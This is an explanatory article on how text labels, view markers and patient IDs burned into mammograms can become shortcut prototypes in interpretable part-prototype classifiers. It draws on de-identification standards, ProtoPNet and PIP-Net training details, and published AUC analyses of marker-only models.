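# Text labels and patient IDs as learned prototypes in mammography AI

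## Writing on mammograms and models that explain by comparison

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Researchers train image classifiers on large collections of mammograms to estimate whether a breast contains cancer. Part-prototype networks are a family of classifiers designed to justify each score by comparison with earlier images. They score an image by how strongly its parts resemble learned prototypes. Each prototype is a stored feature vector (a list of numbers), which users see as the patch of a training image that it matches. On a mammogram, that patch should show something like the edge of a tumour. But training mammograms also contain writing, and the model could learn a prototype that matches a patch of writing.

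Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of open problems in the field, imagine a doctor who wants to evaluate the risk of breast cancer from mammograms and patient features such as age. The trained model turns out to contain a prototype of "text", which might be doctors' notes or patient IDs left on some of the training images. They ask how to replace this prototype with a more medically relevant one without retraining the model from scratch. They point out that deleting it may leave some classes with more prototypes than others and bias the model towards the classes with more.

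The case is hypothetical. Rudin and colleagues report no experiment in which a mammography model learned such a prototype, and they do not estimate how often it would happen. The example still deserves some weight because Chaofan Chen, the survey's second author, had helped develop this kind of model. In 2019, he and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network that later researchers extended to mammography. So at least some of the people who build these models regarded a text prototype, which responds to writing on the image and not to anatomy, as a fault worth planning for.

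### What is written on a mammogram, and why

Regulators require labels on mammograms because a badly labelled image can lead to a missed or wrongly located finding. The US regulation, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires every image to show the patient's name and a second identifier, the examination date, the view and side, the facility's name and location, and the technologist's identity. It also requires a cassette number and, in facilities with several X-ray units, a unit number. The labels must be permanent and legible and must not obscure anatomy. The view and side belong near the axilla, the armpit end of the image.

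That last item is the view marker, a short code such as "RMLO" for the right breast in the mediolateral oblique projection (taken at an angle from the side) or "LCC" for the left breast in the craniocaudal projection (taken from above). Its position has varied. *FDA Warns About Full-Field Digital Mammography Units* (2008) reports the US regulator's concern that view and side did not always appear near the armpit on digital images, on screen or in print, and that another facility, unfamiliar with the equipment, might misread them.

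The labels get into the image in several ways. According to *Clinical Image Testing* (2024), the American College of Radiology's instructions for facilities seeking accreditation, a technologist may lay lead letters in the X-ray beam during the exposure or add computer-generated letters afterwards, and the College considers the two equivalent. They differ slightly for a machine-learning developer, because lead letters cast a shadow on the detector and no later setting can remove them. For film, the College's list also includes the technologist's initials, a cassette number written or pressed onto the screen, a patient identification block near the film's edge, and separate date stickers, which a facility may colour-code by year. When someone digitises such a film, the scanner converts all of these labels, and anything a doctor has written on the film by hand, into pixels along with the breast.

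Technologists also tape small markers to the skin. Diagnostic Imaging's *mammographic markers may lead confusion and liability* describes markers placed over moles, old biopsy sites and lumps that can be felt, with no standard type for each. These markers aren't writing, but unlike a technologist's initials, they can carry medical information. For example, a metal pellet over a lump records that somebody felt a lump there.

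Sources differ on how often digital mammograms, as opposed to scanned film, have writing in their pixels. The current edition of DICOM (2026), the standard for medical image files, notes that the vast majority of imaging techniques do not burn such text into the image, while *Open Platform for the De-Identification of Burned-in Texts in Medical Images* (2024) lists mammography among the techniques where it happens frequently. The frequency probably depends on the hospital. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) studied digital exams from a centre in St. Louis and from the UK's National Health Service. Its cancer image counts and cancer rates for images with and without view markers imply that roughly three quarters of the St. Louis training images carried the markers, against fewer than 4% of the British ones.

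### Burned-in text and header fields

A digital mammogram file consists of a header, which is a list of named fields, and pixel data, which is a grid of brightness values. IHE's *Mammography User's Handbook* (2007), a guide for hospitals from an initiative that gets medical equipment to work together, lists what a mammography unit must put in the header. This includes the patient's name, ID, age and birth date, the operator's name, the institution, the compression force, the X-ray dose, and the side and view, among other fields. Burned-in text is writing stored in the pixel data, as bright pixels in the same grid as the breast.

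An image classifier takes the pixel grid as its input, and it receives header fields only if a developer adds them. Without those fields, a patient ID can become a prototype only if it appears in the pixels.

Hospitals remove identifying details before they share images for research, usually by editing the file header. Replacing a name in the header does not change the pixels, so a name that also appears in the corner of the picture stays there. The Siemens Healthineers *MAMMOMAT B.brilliant VA11 DICOM Conformance Statement* (2025), the technical description of a current mammography unit, lists the changes its software makes during anonymous export. The software replaces the patient's name with a dummy name, writes "Anonymous" in the ID field, empties the birth date, and deletes the institution and the operator. All of these are header attributes.

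DICOM covers text burned into the image in a separate Clean Pixel Data Option, which a hospital may apply on top of the basic header procedure. The option requires removing burned-in information that corresponds to the deleted header fields. According to the accompanying notes, this work can be extremely burdensome and may need a human operator, because software can find text in an image but cannot easily decide whether the text identifies anyone. The notes also require changing the stored pixel values, since a receiving system might ignore a black box laid over them. A box that hides a name from a radiologist may therefore leave the name intact in the array on which a developer trains a model.

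Practice seems to lag behind the standard. Macdonald, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for Efficient De-identification of DICOM Metadata and Burned-in Pixel Text*, describe header cleaning as well established, but say that pixel cleaning is typically manual and that automated high-throughput methods are not yet well validated. *Open Platform for the De-Identification of Burned-in Texts in Medical Images* states that hospitals rarely clean pixels in routine work because they lack free, easy-to-use tools.

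Developers cannot assume that "de-identified" mammograms are free of text, even if the hospital followed de-identification procedures perfectly. These procedures exist to protect privacy, so a hospital can meet the privacy standard by deleting every burned-in name while keeping view markers such as "RMLO", which identify nobody. DICOM allows hospitals to remove all burned-in text, including useful annotations, but does not require it.

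Training on raw images could avoid some of the text labels. A digital unit produces a raw image "for processing" and a display-ready image "for presentation". IHE describes the unit burning view, technical and institutional annotations into the pixels when it sends an image to a film printer, so raw images may well be cleaner, though lead letters would still appear in them.

### What a part-prototype network shows its user

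Part-prototype networks use case-based reasoning, the practice of solving a new problem by finding similar old ones. Rudin and colleagues compare this approach to a bird expert who identifies a species by checking particular features against birds she already knows. ProtoPNet was first applied to photographs of birds from 200 classes. The network compares a new photograph with stored patches from its training photographs. It might explain that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because one region of the photograph resembles the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow and another resembles the wing bars of one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports accuracy comparable to that of networks that offer no such explanation.

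The user sees the new image, the stored patch, and an activation map showing how strongly each region of the image matches that prototype. The network turns the matches into scores and adds them up for each class. In a mammography version, a radiologist might see a region of the new mammogram beside a patch from an earlier patient's mammogram, with the claim that the two look alike and that the likeness counts towards "malignant". For a text prototype, the patch shows a label.

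A more common kind of explanation is the saliency map, a heatmap computed after training that suggests which pixels influenced a prediction. Developers can apply the technique to networks that were never designed to provide explanations. A saliency map can also expose a shortcut. Tsue and colleagues cite work on a chest X-ray classifier in which the heatmap highlighted artifacts in the image. But a heatmap only marks a location, without showing an example of the feature the network detected there. If it highlights a dense part of the breast, the radiologist still has to guess whether the network responded to a mass, the mass's outline or the density of the surrounding tissue. A prototype is supposed to narrow the guess by supplying an example of the feature.

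A second difference may matter more for text. Each heatmap belongs to one image, so a reviewer has to come across an image whose heatmap highlights a label to find the problem. The prototypes are a fixed set inside the model, so a reviewer can check all of them before the model is used on patients. A patch with letters on it should stand out, especially since US rules keep labels clear of the anatomy.

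Proponents of these networks expected doctors to be able to check them, and Rudin and colleagues explain why by dividing the model's work into two steps. In the first, the network converts an image into features. A person may be unable to follow that conversion but may still be able to confirm by eye that a particular feature is present. In the second, the network combines the features by a simple calculation that a person can follow, usually a weighted sum of a few terms. Checking a prototype this way requires knowledge of breasts, not of neural networks. Rudin and colleagues add that an interpretable model need not win users' trust, but lets them decide whether to trust it. A radiologist who finds a patient ID among the reasons for a cancer score has good reason not to trust the model.

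Advocates of the method expect this, but the survey describes no trial in which doctors examined prototypes and caught the bad ones. The argument also depends on the displayed patch faithfully representing what the network responds to, which needs to be tested separately.

### What reaches the radiologist's screen

Software has long marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In the workflow that IHE described in 2007, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system receives the raw image and produces a structured report, and the radiologist's workstation draws the resulting marks over the display image. Siemens Healthineers' 2025 unit can still create, send, store and display this type of report. The marks show the radiologist where to look, but they don't come with a patch from another woman's mammogram for comparison, as a prototype explanation would.

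Documents about file formats cannot show what a given AI product displays in 2026, or whether any product in clinical use relies on prototypes. Research models that rely on prototypes do exist. Rudin and colleagues mention a 2021 extension of ProtoPNet to digital mammography by Barnett and colleagues, and *Mammo-SAE* (2025), a paper on the internal features of mammography models, cites two other papers on prototype models for breast cancer, by Pathak and colleagues and by Choukali and colleagues. These papers do not show whether hospitals use such models.

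The distinction between the two kinds of system may also be weakening. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) describes recent methods that extract prototype explanations from trained networks without retraining the part that turns images into features. A vendor with a conventional classifier could in principle add a prototype display later. If the classifier had learned to rely on text labels in the images, the display might then show a patch of text as a prototype.

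### Shortcuts and AUC

A text prototype is a sign that a network has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the available data but has no medical connection with the disease. Suppose a hospital sends women with worrying results to a second clinic, whose machine prints text on its images in a different typeface. Cancers will be more common among the images with that typeface, so a network that learns to recognise it will classify more images correctly without learning anything about breasts.

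Developers usually measure how well a classifier separates cancers from non-cancers by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer case. For example, two cancers and three healthy exams form six pairs of one cancer and one healthy exam. If the cancer scores higher in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that ranks exams by the typeface of their text labels can get the same AUC as one that ranks them by tumours.

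Rudin and colleagues describe text in medical images as information that improves accuracy on the training images but not on the test images. That seems right for a patient ID, because the network can memorise the number, but the number will not recur on a new patient's mammogram. View markers can help on test images too, because the same few codes appear on thousands of images. Tsue and colleagues trained a model on view markers with the breast removed, and kept each patient's exams within a single portion of the data so that the test patients were new to the model. The model still ranked those patients' cancers better than chance. If a developer draws the test set from the same hospitals as the training set, such a shortcut can also raise the test AUC, so a good test result is not evidence that the model has ignored the writing.

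## How a text label becomes a prototype

A part-prototype network learns to match a printed label if doing so lowers its training loss, the number that training minimizes. Whether that happens depends on how the network computes a score and what the loss contains. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, describes both in full.

### From pixels to a class score

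ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, a standard image network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture and outputs a coarse grid. In the bird experiments, Chen and colleagues shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network turned it into a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell corresponds roughly to a 32-by-32-pixel square. Each cell holds a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe what the filters detected there. A prototype is a vector of the same length.

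The network compares every cell with every prototype. It subtracts one vector from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. The sum is the squared distance d, which is 0 when the two vectors are identical. A formula then converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and the small positive constant ε keeps the result finite when d is 0. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of about 9.2. The similarity falls to 0.69 at d = 1 and approaches 0 as the distance grows.

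The 49 similarities for one prototype form its activation map. The network keeps only the largest, a step called max pooling. The explanation shows the user where the best match was, but only its similarity value enters the score. A label in the corner can therefore count as much as a tumour in the middle of the breast.

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which extends ProtoPNet to mammography, uses the same distance and similarity formulas on a 14-by-14 grid. It averages the nine highest similarities instead of taking only the highest (max pooling). A short marker that fills one or two cells would therefore score lower than under max pooling, though a long line of text could still fill nine cells.

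In the last step, the network multiplies each similarity by its last-layer weight and adds up the results for each class. It then converts the class scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters:

probability of malignancy = 1 / (1 + e^(benign score − malignant score))

### A worked score

Suppose a network has three prototypes: the edge of a malignant lesion, a patch of printed text from a malignant training image, and the smooth outline of a benign lump. Each has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, and ε is 0.0001. A new mammogram shows a lump that resembles the benign prototype (d = 1) more than the malignant lesion prototype (d = 3). A label in the corner is in the same style as the text prototype (d = 0.05).

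| Prototype | Class | d with label | Similarity | d without label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion edge | malignant | 3 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Printed text | malignant | 0.05 | 3.04 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Smooth outline | benign | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |

The malignant score is 0.29 + 3.04 = 3.33 and the benign score is 0.69, so the probability of malignancy is about 0.93. If someone erases the label and leaves the breast unchanged, the network still uses the text prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image, but that match is now poor (d = 4). The malignant score drops to 0.51 and the probability of malignancy to about 0.45.

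With weights of 1, each malignant prototype multiplies the odds of malignancy by (d + 1)/(d + ε). The lesion prototype multiplies them by 1.33, and the text prototype multiplies them by about 21. A radiologist reading the explanation for this image would see that a patch of print contributed 3.04 of the 3.33 points in favour of cancer.

### What the training loss rewards

Chen and colleagues assign every prototype to a class before training begins, with ten prototypes for each bird species. Training then has three stages, which a developer can repeat. The first stage adjusts the filters and the prototypes together to minimise

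cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The two λ values set how much the other terms count. Clst, the cluster cost, is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training image and any prototype of that image's class, averaged over all training images. Sep, the separation cost, is the negative of the same average computed for prototypes of the other classes. Minimising Clst gives each image at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class, and minimising Sep keeps its cells away from the prototypes of other classes.

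Suppose most malignant training images carry a certain printed label and few benign ones do. If a malignant prototype matches the label, each labelled cancer image has a cell very close to that prototype, so Clst is low. Few benign images contain anything close to the prototype, so it barely worsens Sep. Cross-entropy also falls, because the label separates the classes in the training data.

Because Clst uses a minimum, a text label can also slow the network's learning about the tumour in the same image. For each image, only the closest prototype of the right class enters the sum. Once the text prototype is the closest match in a labelled cancer image, Clst stops pulling the lesion prototypes towards the tumour there. Cross-entropy can still pull them, but more weakly as the network becomes confident of the right answer.

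During this stage, Chen and colleagues hold the last-layer weights fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. A text prototype assigned to "malignant" therefore counts towards "malignant" and against "benign" from the first training step. With these weights, the worked example gives a probability of 0.98 with the label and 0.43 without it.

The second stage, prototype projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training images of its class. It searches every cell of every such image, including the corners. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the network's confident, correct predictions stay the same if projection moves the prototypes by a small enough amount. Projection lets a user see a prototype as a piece of a real image. To draw that piece, Chen and colleagues compute the prototype's activation map on the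 source image and cut out the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of activation values.

The third stage optimises only the last-layer weights. It penalises the size of the weights that link prototypes to classes other than their own, which pushes these weights towards zero. *ProtoMask* (2025), a paper on a related model, reports that ProtoPNet still struggles to avoid negative weights. The penalty does not apply to the weight that links a prototype to its own class, so it does not reduce the weight between a text prototype and "malignant".

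None of these steps uses the position of a cell. Shuffling the cells in each image's grid would leave the class scores, both loss terms and the projected prototypes the same, and would change only the activation maps. Barnett and colleagues later added a loss term that does depend on position, using regions that a radiologist had marked.

Without such a term, prototypes can represent any part of the image that separates the classes. *ProtoMask* compared several part-prototype networks and found that the existing ones focus mostly on the background. The comparison didn't involve printed labels, but it suggests that training on class labels alone does not keep prototypes on the object.

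Chen and colleagues can remove some irrelevant prototypes by looking at the training patches nearest to each one. If these patches come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually represents background, and the software can prune it automatically. This check should catch a label that appears equally often on malignant and benign images, which does little harm. A label that appears mainly on cancers can work as a shortcut, but it would pass the check because its nearest patches come mostly from one class.

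### Why print is easy to match

A feature that correlates with cancer can still be hard to learn, because the network has to represent it by vectors that lie close together in different images. Printed text makes this easy. Labels on a digital mammogram are usually bright letters on the black background beside the breast, so their contrast is about as high as the image allows. ProtoPNet and IAIA-BL also start from filters trained on ordinary photographs. These filters already respond strongly to sharp edges, which make up most of a letter.

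Print also varies very little. One machine prints labels in the same typeface and size for every patient, so cells that contain them should have similar vectors. Tumours, however, differ in size, shape and brightness, and other tissue often covers them. In Barnett and colleagues' dataset, a radiologist judged that 579 of the 1,136 masses had obscured margins. The researchers left these out of the training data because an obscured margin is a poor guide to whether a mass is malignant.

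A fixed position also helps a label become a prototype, even though ProtoPNet ignores position when it computes the score. A label that always sits in the same place has the same surroundings. The cell then contains letters and black background, with no breast tissue that would vary between patients.

The similarity formula magnifies these advantages. Halving the distance from 4 to 2 adds 0.18 to the similarity, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds about 0.65. A near copy therefore scores far higher than a loose resemblance, and near copies are much easier to find among printed labels than among tumours.

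Random changes to the training images, which developers use to get more varied examples from a small dataset, offer limited protection. Barnett and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and cropped their images. This varies the orientation of any text, but the strokes keep their contrast and regular spacing. Training only on the area around the lesion should help more. Barnett and colleagues did this for each mass, which probably excluded most labels at the edge of the mammogram.

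### What a patient ID could add

Rudin and colleagues included patient IDs in their example of unwanted text. A prototype that matches an ID probably responds to the look of printed digits rather than to one patient's number. A routine screening exam has four images, so a given number may appear on only four images in a training set of thousands. Clst and cross-entropy are averages over the whole set, so matching those four images would barely change them. The network also has few prototypes to spare. Barnett and colleagues began with five for each type of mass margin and ended with three or four.

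Preprocessing may make the digits in a patient ID unreadable. If a mammogram is 4,000 pixels high and each digit is 40 pixels high, shrinking the image to the 224 pixels that Chen and colleagues used for birds leaves each digit about two pixels high. The ID becomes a row of bright specks. A network that takes larger images would keep more detail.

Projection can hide from the user that a prototype detects print in general. The procedure replaces the prototype with a vector from one training image, so the display shows one patient's actual number, and the user might conclude that the network had memorised that patient. To check, the user could look at other images that strongly activate the prototype. If they carry many different numbers, the prototype detects print rather than a particular patient's number.

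An ID could still help a model predict the diagnosis if the share of cancers in the dataset differs between sites or years. Hospitals may begin their IDs with a site code, and a prefix shared by thousands of patients is as easy to learn as a view marker. If hospitals issue IDs in sequence, the leading digits also show roughly when a patient registered.

Patient IDs carried information about cancer in the data for the KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining contest on early detection of breast cancer. Perlich, Melville and colleagues won the contest, and their report, *Breast cancer identification*, lists predictive information in the patient identifier first among the most important parts of their solution, ahead of a classifier built on the 117 features that the organisers supplied. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues discuss the lessons of this contest and another under the heading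 of information leakage, which means that a dataset contains clues to the answer that would be missing in real use. The winning team's classifier worked on a table of numbers, so the contest does not show that an image network would read the information in an ID from pixels.

If the same woman appears in both the training and test data, a network can also memorise her ID, or anything else distinctive about her images, and reproduce her earlier diagnosis. Barnett and colleagues prevented this by keeping every test patient out of the rest of the data.

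Splitting by examination is a weaker safeguard. It keeps the images from one visit together, but it could put one of a patient's visits in the training set and another in the test set. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) split their hip and ankle X-rays this way in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, but they reduced the risk by excluding follow-up examinations and removing identifying information.

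### How a marking comes to correlate with cancer

A text label can lower the training loss only if it is more common in one class than in the other. This can happen unintentionally when a dataset combines images from different places.

In another invented case, one hospital contributes 1,000 images, all with a particular printed label, and 300 of them show cancer. A second hospital contributes 4,000 images without the label, and 200 of them show cancer. The label appears on 60% of the cancer images and about 16% of the others. A model that detected only the label would have an AUC of about 0.72, if ties count as half. Label frequency also differed by source in Tsue and colleagues' data, where view markers were common in the St. Louis images and rare in the British ones.

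The type of clinic can have the same effect within one hospital. Besides printing labels in a different typeface, as in the earlier example, a clinic that follows up worrying results takes extra views, such as magnified images, that have their own codes. The code for a magnified view indicates that someone was already concerned, although it doesn't describe the tissue.

Nauta and colleagues found a close parallel in their hip X-rays. Of the 42 prototypes relevant to the fracture class, 20 responded only to one view. Staff take that view in the emergency room when a patient cannot move, and immobile patients often have a broken hip. The choice of view therefore reflected what staff already knew about the patient.

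Because cancers are rare, a research team may gather them from fifteen years of records but take healthy exams, which are plentiful, from only the last two. Any change in typeface, label layout or equipment over those fifteen years will then separate the classes to some extent. If the older images are scanned films, their date stickers and handwriting will too.

Doctors' notes can be the most direct link between text and a suspicious finding, because the radiologist writes them after seeing the finding. For example, a radiologist may circle a suspicious area on a film or write a measurement beside it. A developer who later digitises that film gives the network both the evidence and the radiologist's conclusion about it.

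The correlation is sometimes obvious, even extreme. Nauta and colleagues also used ISIC, a public collection of skin lesion photographs. Half of the benign images contain coloured calibration patches, and none of the malignant ones do.

These causes lead to different failures in use. If a hospital prints the same label on every mammogram, a text prototype adds roughly the same amount to every malignant score. The ranking of patients barely changes, so the hospital's AUC could look fine, but all the probabilities are too high and more healthy women cross the threshold for further tests. Doctors' notes make scores too low instead. A new mammogram has no note yet, so a woman with cancer doesn't get the points that similar women in the training data received.

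### PIP-Net and text without influence

ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to a class before the prototype has matched anything. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) describe a network that instead learns recurring visual patterns first, without class labels, and then learns which of them predict a class.

PIP-Net also divides an image into a grid, but each position in a cell's feature vector stands for one prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors to measure distances from. The network scales the numbers in each cell to add up to 1, and a user can read each number as the probability that the cell shows that prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value anywhere on the grid.

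In the first training stage, the software makes two altered copies of every image, for example by changing the colours. An alignment loss compares the vectors z′ and z″ of corresponding cells in the two copies. It is the average of −log(z′ · z″), where z′ · z″ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The loss is zero when both copies assign each cell entirely to the same prototype.

The network could achieve this trivially by assigning every cell of every image to a single prototype. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents that by penalising any prototype that is absent from a whole batch of training images. The class layer stays frozen and unused, so the diagnosis does not influence the prototypes at this stage. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes the resulting prototypes as general features that do not depend on class.

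Common text labels, such as view markers, meet both requirements. An altered copy of a label still looks like a label, and these markers will appear in most batches. Nauta and colleagues used batches of 64 images in their medical experiments, so a prototype for one patient's ID would be missing from nearly all of them, and the tanh loss would penalise it.

The second stage adds a classification loss and trains the whole network. It mainly adjusts the weights between prototypes and classes, but also refines the prototypes. The weights cannot be negative. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applied PIP-Net's public code to chest X-rays, explains that the software repeatedly shrinks small weights towards zero during this stage. During prediction, the software also sets weak prototype matches to zero.

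A text prototype can therefore end up with a weight of zero for every class. In their medical experiments, Nauta and colleagues found that some prototypes present after the first stage, for markers, tags and background, were irrelevant to the classification. The network they used has 768 possible prototypes, but the finished ankle model gave a non-zero weight to only 29 of them, and the hip model to 99.

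*Beyond $L_2$* (2026), a paper on formal explanations for prototype networks, points out that the prototypes with non-zero weights are enough to calculate PIP-Net's exact score for the predicted class. In a traditional ProtoPNet, by contrast, every prototype influences every class at least slightly.

A reviewer who finds a text prototype in PIP-Net has to check its last-layer weights before calling it a shortcut. If the weights are all zero, the prototype adds nothing to any class score, though it does show that the training images contain writing, which may matter for privacy. If the writing correlates with the diagnosis, the second stage of training can give the prototype a positive weight. This happened in a PIP-Net model for bone X-rays, where a prototype of rotated text counted towards "normal".

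## What markings alone reveal about a cancer label

A researcher can measure how much printed text helps predict a cancer diagnosis by removing the breast from every mammogram, leaving the text, and training a classifier on what remains. Tsue and colleagues did this with view markers, as part of a wider search for shortcuts in two collections of digital mammograms.

### A model that saw no breast tissue

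The researchers trained on 120,112 US exams from St. Louis, 3,467 of them with cancer, and 16,693 UK exams, 5,655 of them with cancer. They counted an exam as cancer if a biopsy within 12 months found a malignancy or the radiologist had recorded a known one. They counted it as non-cancer only if two years of follow-up showed no signs of cancer, and they excluded exams that met neither condition. They tested on 11,593 US screening exams with 102 cancers and 1,880 UK screening exams with 590, all from women not in the training data.

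The researchers used EfficientNet-B0, a standard convolutional network without prototypes. The results therefore concern information in the images that any classifier could use, and they do not show what a part-prototype network would learn. To score an exam, the researchers averaged the image scores for each breast and took the higher average.

The marker-only model learned to predict cancer from images that showed only the view markers. Its AUC was 0.691 on the US exams (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736) and 0.542 on the UK exams (0.514 to 0.572). A model trained on the breasts, with the markers removed, reached 0.838 on the US exams, so the marker-only model's margin above chance (0.5) was more than half as large.

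### A missing marker as evidence of cancer

Among the US training images, cancer was about twice as common in those without a view marker (2.6%) as in those with one (1.2%). Tsue and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate a missing marker with cancer.

Their image counts allow a check. Take a rule that only asks whether the marker is missing. Its true positive rate is the share of cancer images without a marker, and its false positive rate is the share of other images without one. Such a rule gives only two scores, so many pairs tie. If each tie counts as half a win,

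AUC = 0.5 + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

| Test images | Cancer images without a marker | Other images without a marker | AUC of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 409 of 955 (43%) | 14,773 of 60,707 (24%) | 0.59 |
| UK | 1,451 of 1,495 (97%) | 6,115 of 6,312 (97%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 1,860 of 2,450 (76%) | 20,888 of 67,019 (31%) | 0.72 |

The AUCs in the table are calculated from the published counts; Tsue and colleagues do not report them. For the US images, the rule's AUC is 0.59, well below the model's 0.691.

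The two figures can differ because the counts cover single images from both screening and diagnostic exams (diagnostic exams follow up a symptom or a worrying screening result), while the model's AUC is for whole screening exams. Combining several images can also strengthen a signal that is weak in each one.

The images given to the model also showed each marker's appearance. US markers are bright and include text, while UK markers are dimmer and have none. If marker style also varied within a hospital, for example between scanners, the model could use it to separate cancers from non-cancers there too. Cancer was four times as common in US screening exams from the newer of two scanner models (1.2% against 0.3%).

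The UK result suggests that something of this kind happened. Missing markers barely help predict cancer in the UK test images, yet the model still did slightly better than chance on the UK exams. So the doubled cancer rate among unmarked images is probably only part of the explanation.

In a part-prototype network, a prototype of blank background could encode this shortcut if it showed the place where the marker usually sits. If that place has distinctive surroundings, such as the corner of the image or the edge of the armpit, the prototype would match unmarked images better than marked ones. An arbitrary patch of black would not work, because marked images also contain plenty of black and would match it just as well.

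A text prototype assigned to "non-cancer" would have the same effect, because only marked images would gain "non-cancer" points, leaving unmarked images with a relatively higher cancer score. In the bone X-ray model, the prototype of rotated text worked this way by counting towards "normal".

Both versions are easy to overlook. A reviewer who looks for letters among the reasons for a cancer score will find none, and a black patch looks like harmless filler.

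### The AUC paradox

In the last row of the table, the missing-marker rule has an AUC of 0.59 on US images and 0.50 on UK images, but 0.72 on the two together. Tsue and colleagues found the same pattern in their main cancer model and named it the AUC paradox. That model scored 0.838 on US exams and 0.892 on UK exams, but 0.945 on the combined set.

The explanation is that about 77% of the pairs compared in the combined AUC consist of a UK cancer and a US non-cancer. A network can rank most of those pairs correctly just by giving UK exams higher scores. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the UK test exams and 0.9% of the US ones, because the UK collection was deliberately built with a high share of cancers. UK exams therefore supplied 590 of the 692 cancers, while US exams supplied 11,491 of the 12,781 non-cancers.

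The main model gave British exams higher scores. Tsue and colleagues calculated one AUC for British cancers against American non-cancers and another for American cancers against British non-cancers. The first was 0.367 higher. Combined with the three AUCs above, this gap implies that the two were about 0.98 and 0.61.

They also derive a formula for the effect. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and that cancers score higher than non-cancers by an average of *a* in both datasets. The model adds a constant *m* to every score in the second dataset. That dataset supplies a share p₁ of all the cancers and p₀ of all the non-cancers. Then

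combined AUC − separate AUC = (1 − p₀) p₁ [Φ((a + m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)] + p₀ (1 − p₁) [Φ((a − m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term is the gain from pairs in which the shift helps, and the second is the loss from pairs in which it hurts. For example, let each dataset have an AUC of 0.70, which makes *a* about 0.74. If the second dataset supplies 80% of the cancers and 20% of the non-cancers, and m is 1, the gain is 0.122 and the loss is 0.011. The combined AUC is about 0.81, although the model is no better than 0.70 in either dataset.

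To weaken the shortcut, Tsue and colleagues retrained the model with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both countries. They then trained a third version on screening exams only.

| Model | US screening exams | UK screening exams | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced between countries | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

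Each change improved the results within both countries but lowered the combined AUC. A developer who chose among the three models by combined AUC would have picked the one that performed worst in both countries.

The third version addressed a shortcut based on exam type. In the US test data, 10.2% of diagnostic exams showed cancer, compared with 0.9% of screening exams. The balanced model had an AUC of 0.861 on screening exams and 0.862 on diagnostic exams, but 0.903 on the two combined. Training without diagnostic exams removed this inflation but lowered the AUC on diagnostic exams to 0.809. Tsue and colleagues acknowledge that exam type could count as a valid signal, since women who need a diagnostic exam are more likely to have cancer, but they still recommend reporting results for the two groups separately.

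Scanner model was another shortcut, and it was not corrected. The final model tended to give higher scores to exams from the newer scanner, and cancer was more common among those exams in both countries. The evidence for the older US scanner is limited because the test set included only 14 cancers from it.

### New patients and new hospitals

The marker-only model is a counterexample to the claim by Rudin and colleagues that text improves accuracy only on the training images. But its test exams came from the same two sites as its training exams, which Tsue and colleagues list as a limitation. View markers may not help at a hospital with different labelling habits. The model's AUC was close to chance in one of the two countries, even though it trained on images from both.

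If "accuracy" means the share of correct yes-or-no answers, a view marker alone may not improve it, even on the training images. At cancer rates of 1.2% and 2.6%, the best guess is "no cancer" whether or not the marker is present, but the marker does change the ranking of patients, which AUC measures.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested similar models on chest X-rays from another source. They made five versions of a dataset of 93,203 images from PadChest, a public collection, and trained a separate network on each. One version contained the full images. Two kept only the lungs, cut out either along their outline or as a rectangle, and two kept everything except the lungs, using the same two shapes. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* in 2025.

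All five networks did well on PadChest test images with the same masking. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, their AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even the network trained without the rectangle around the lungs reached at least 0.74 on each of the five conditions. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, so the networks probably used features that a doctor would not.

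The networks trained without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63 on full images from a different collection, ChestX-ray14. The drop fits the idea that shortcuts do not transfer between sources, but these networks had never seen a full image, and the network trained on full images also did poorly on ChestX-ray14, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.72.

Sourget and colleagues did not separate text from the other things around the lungs. Their heatmaps highlighted pacemakers and the edges of the image. In a parallel experiment on eye photographs, the heatmaps highlighted border areas that differ between cameras and, for one camera, contain text.

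### Clues that remain without the text

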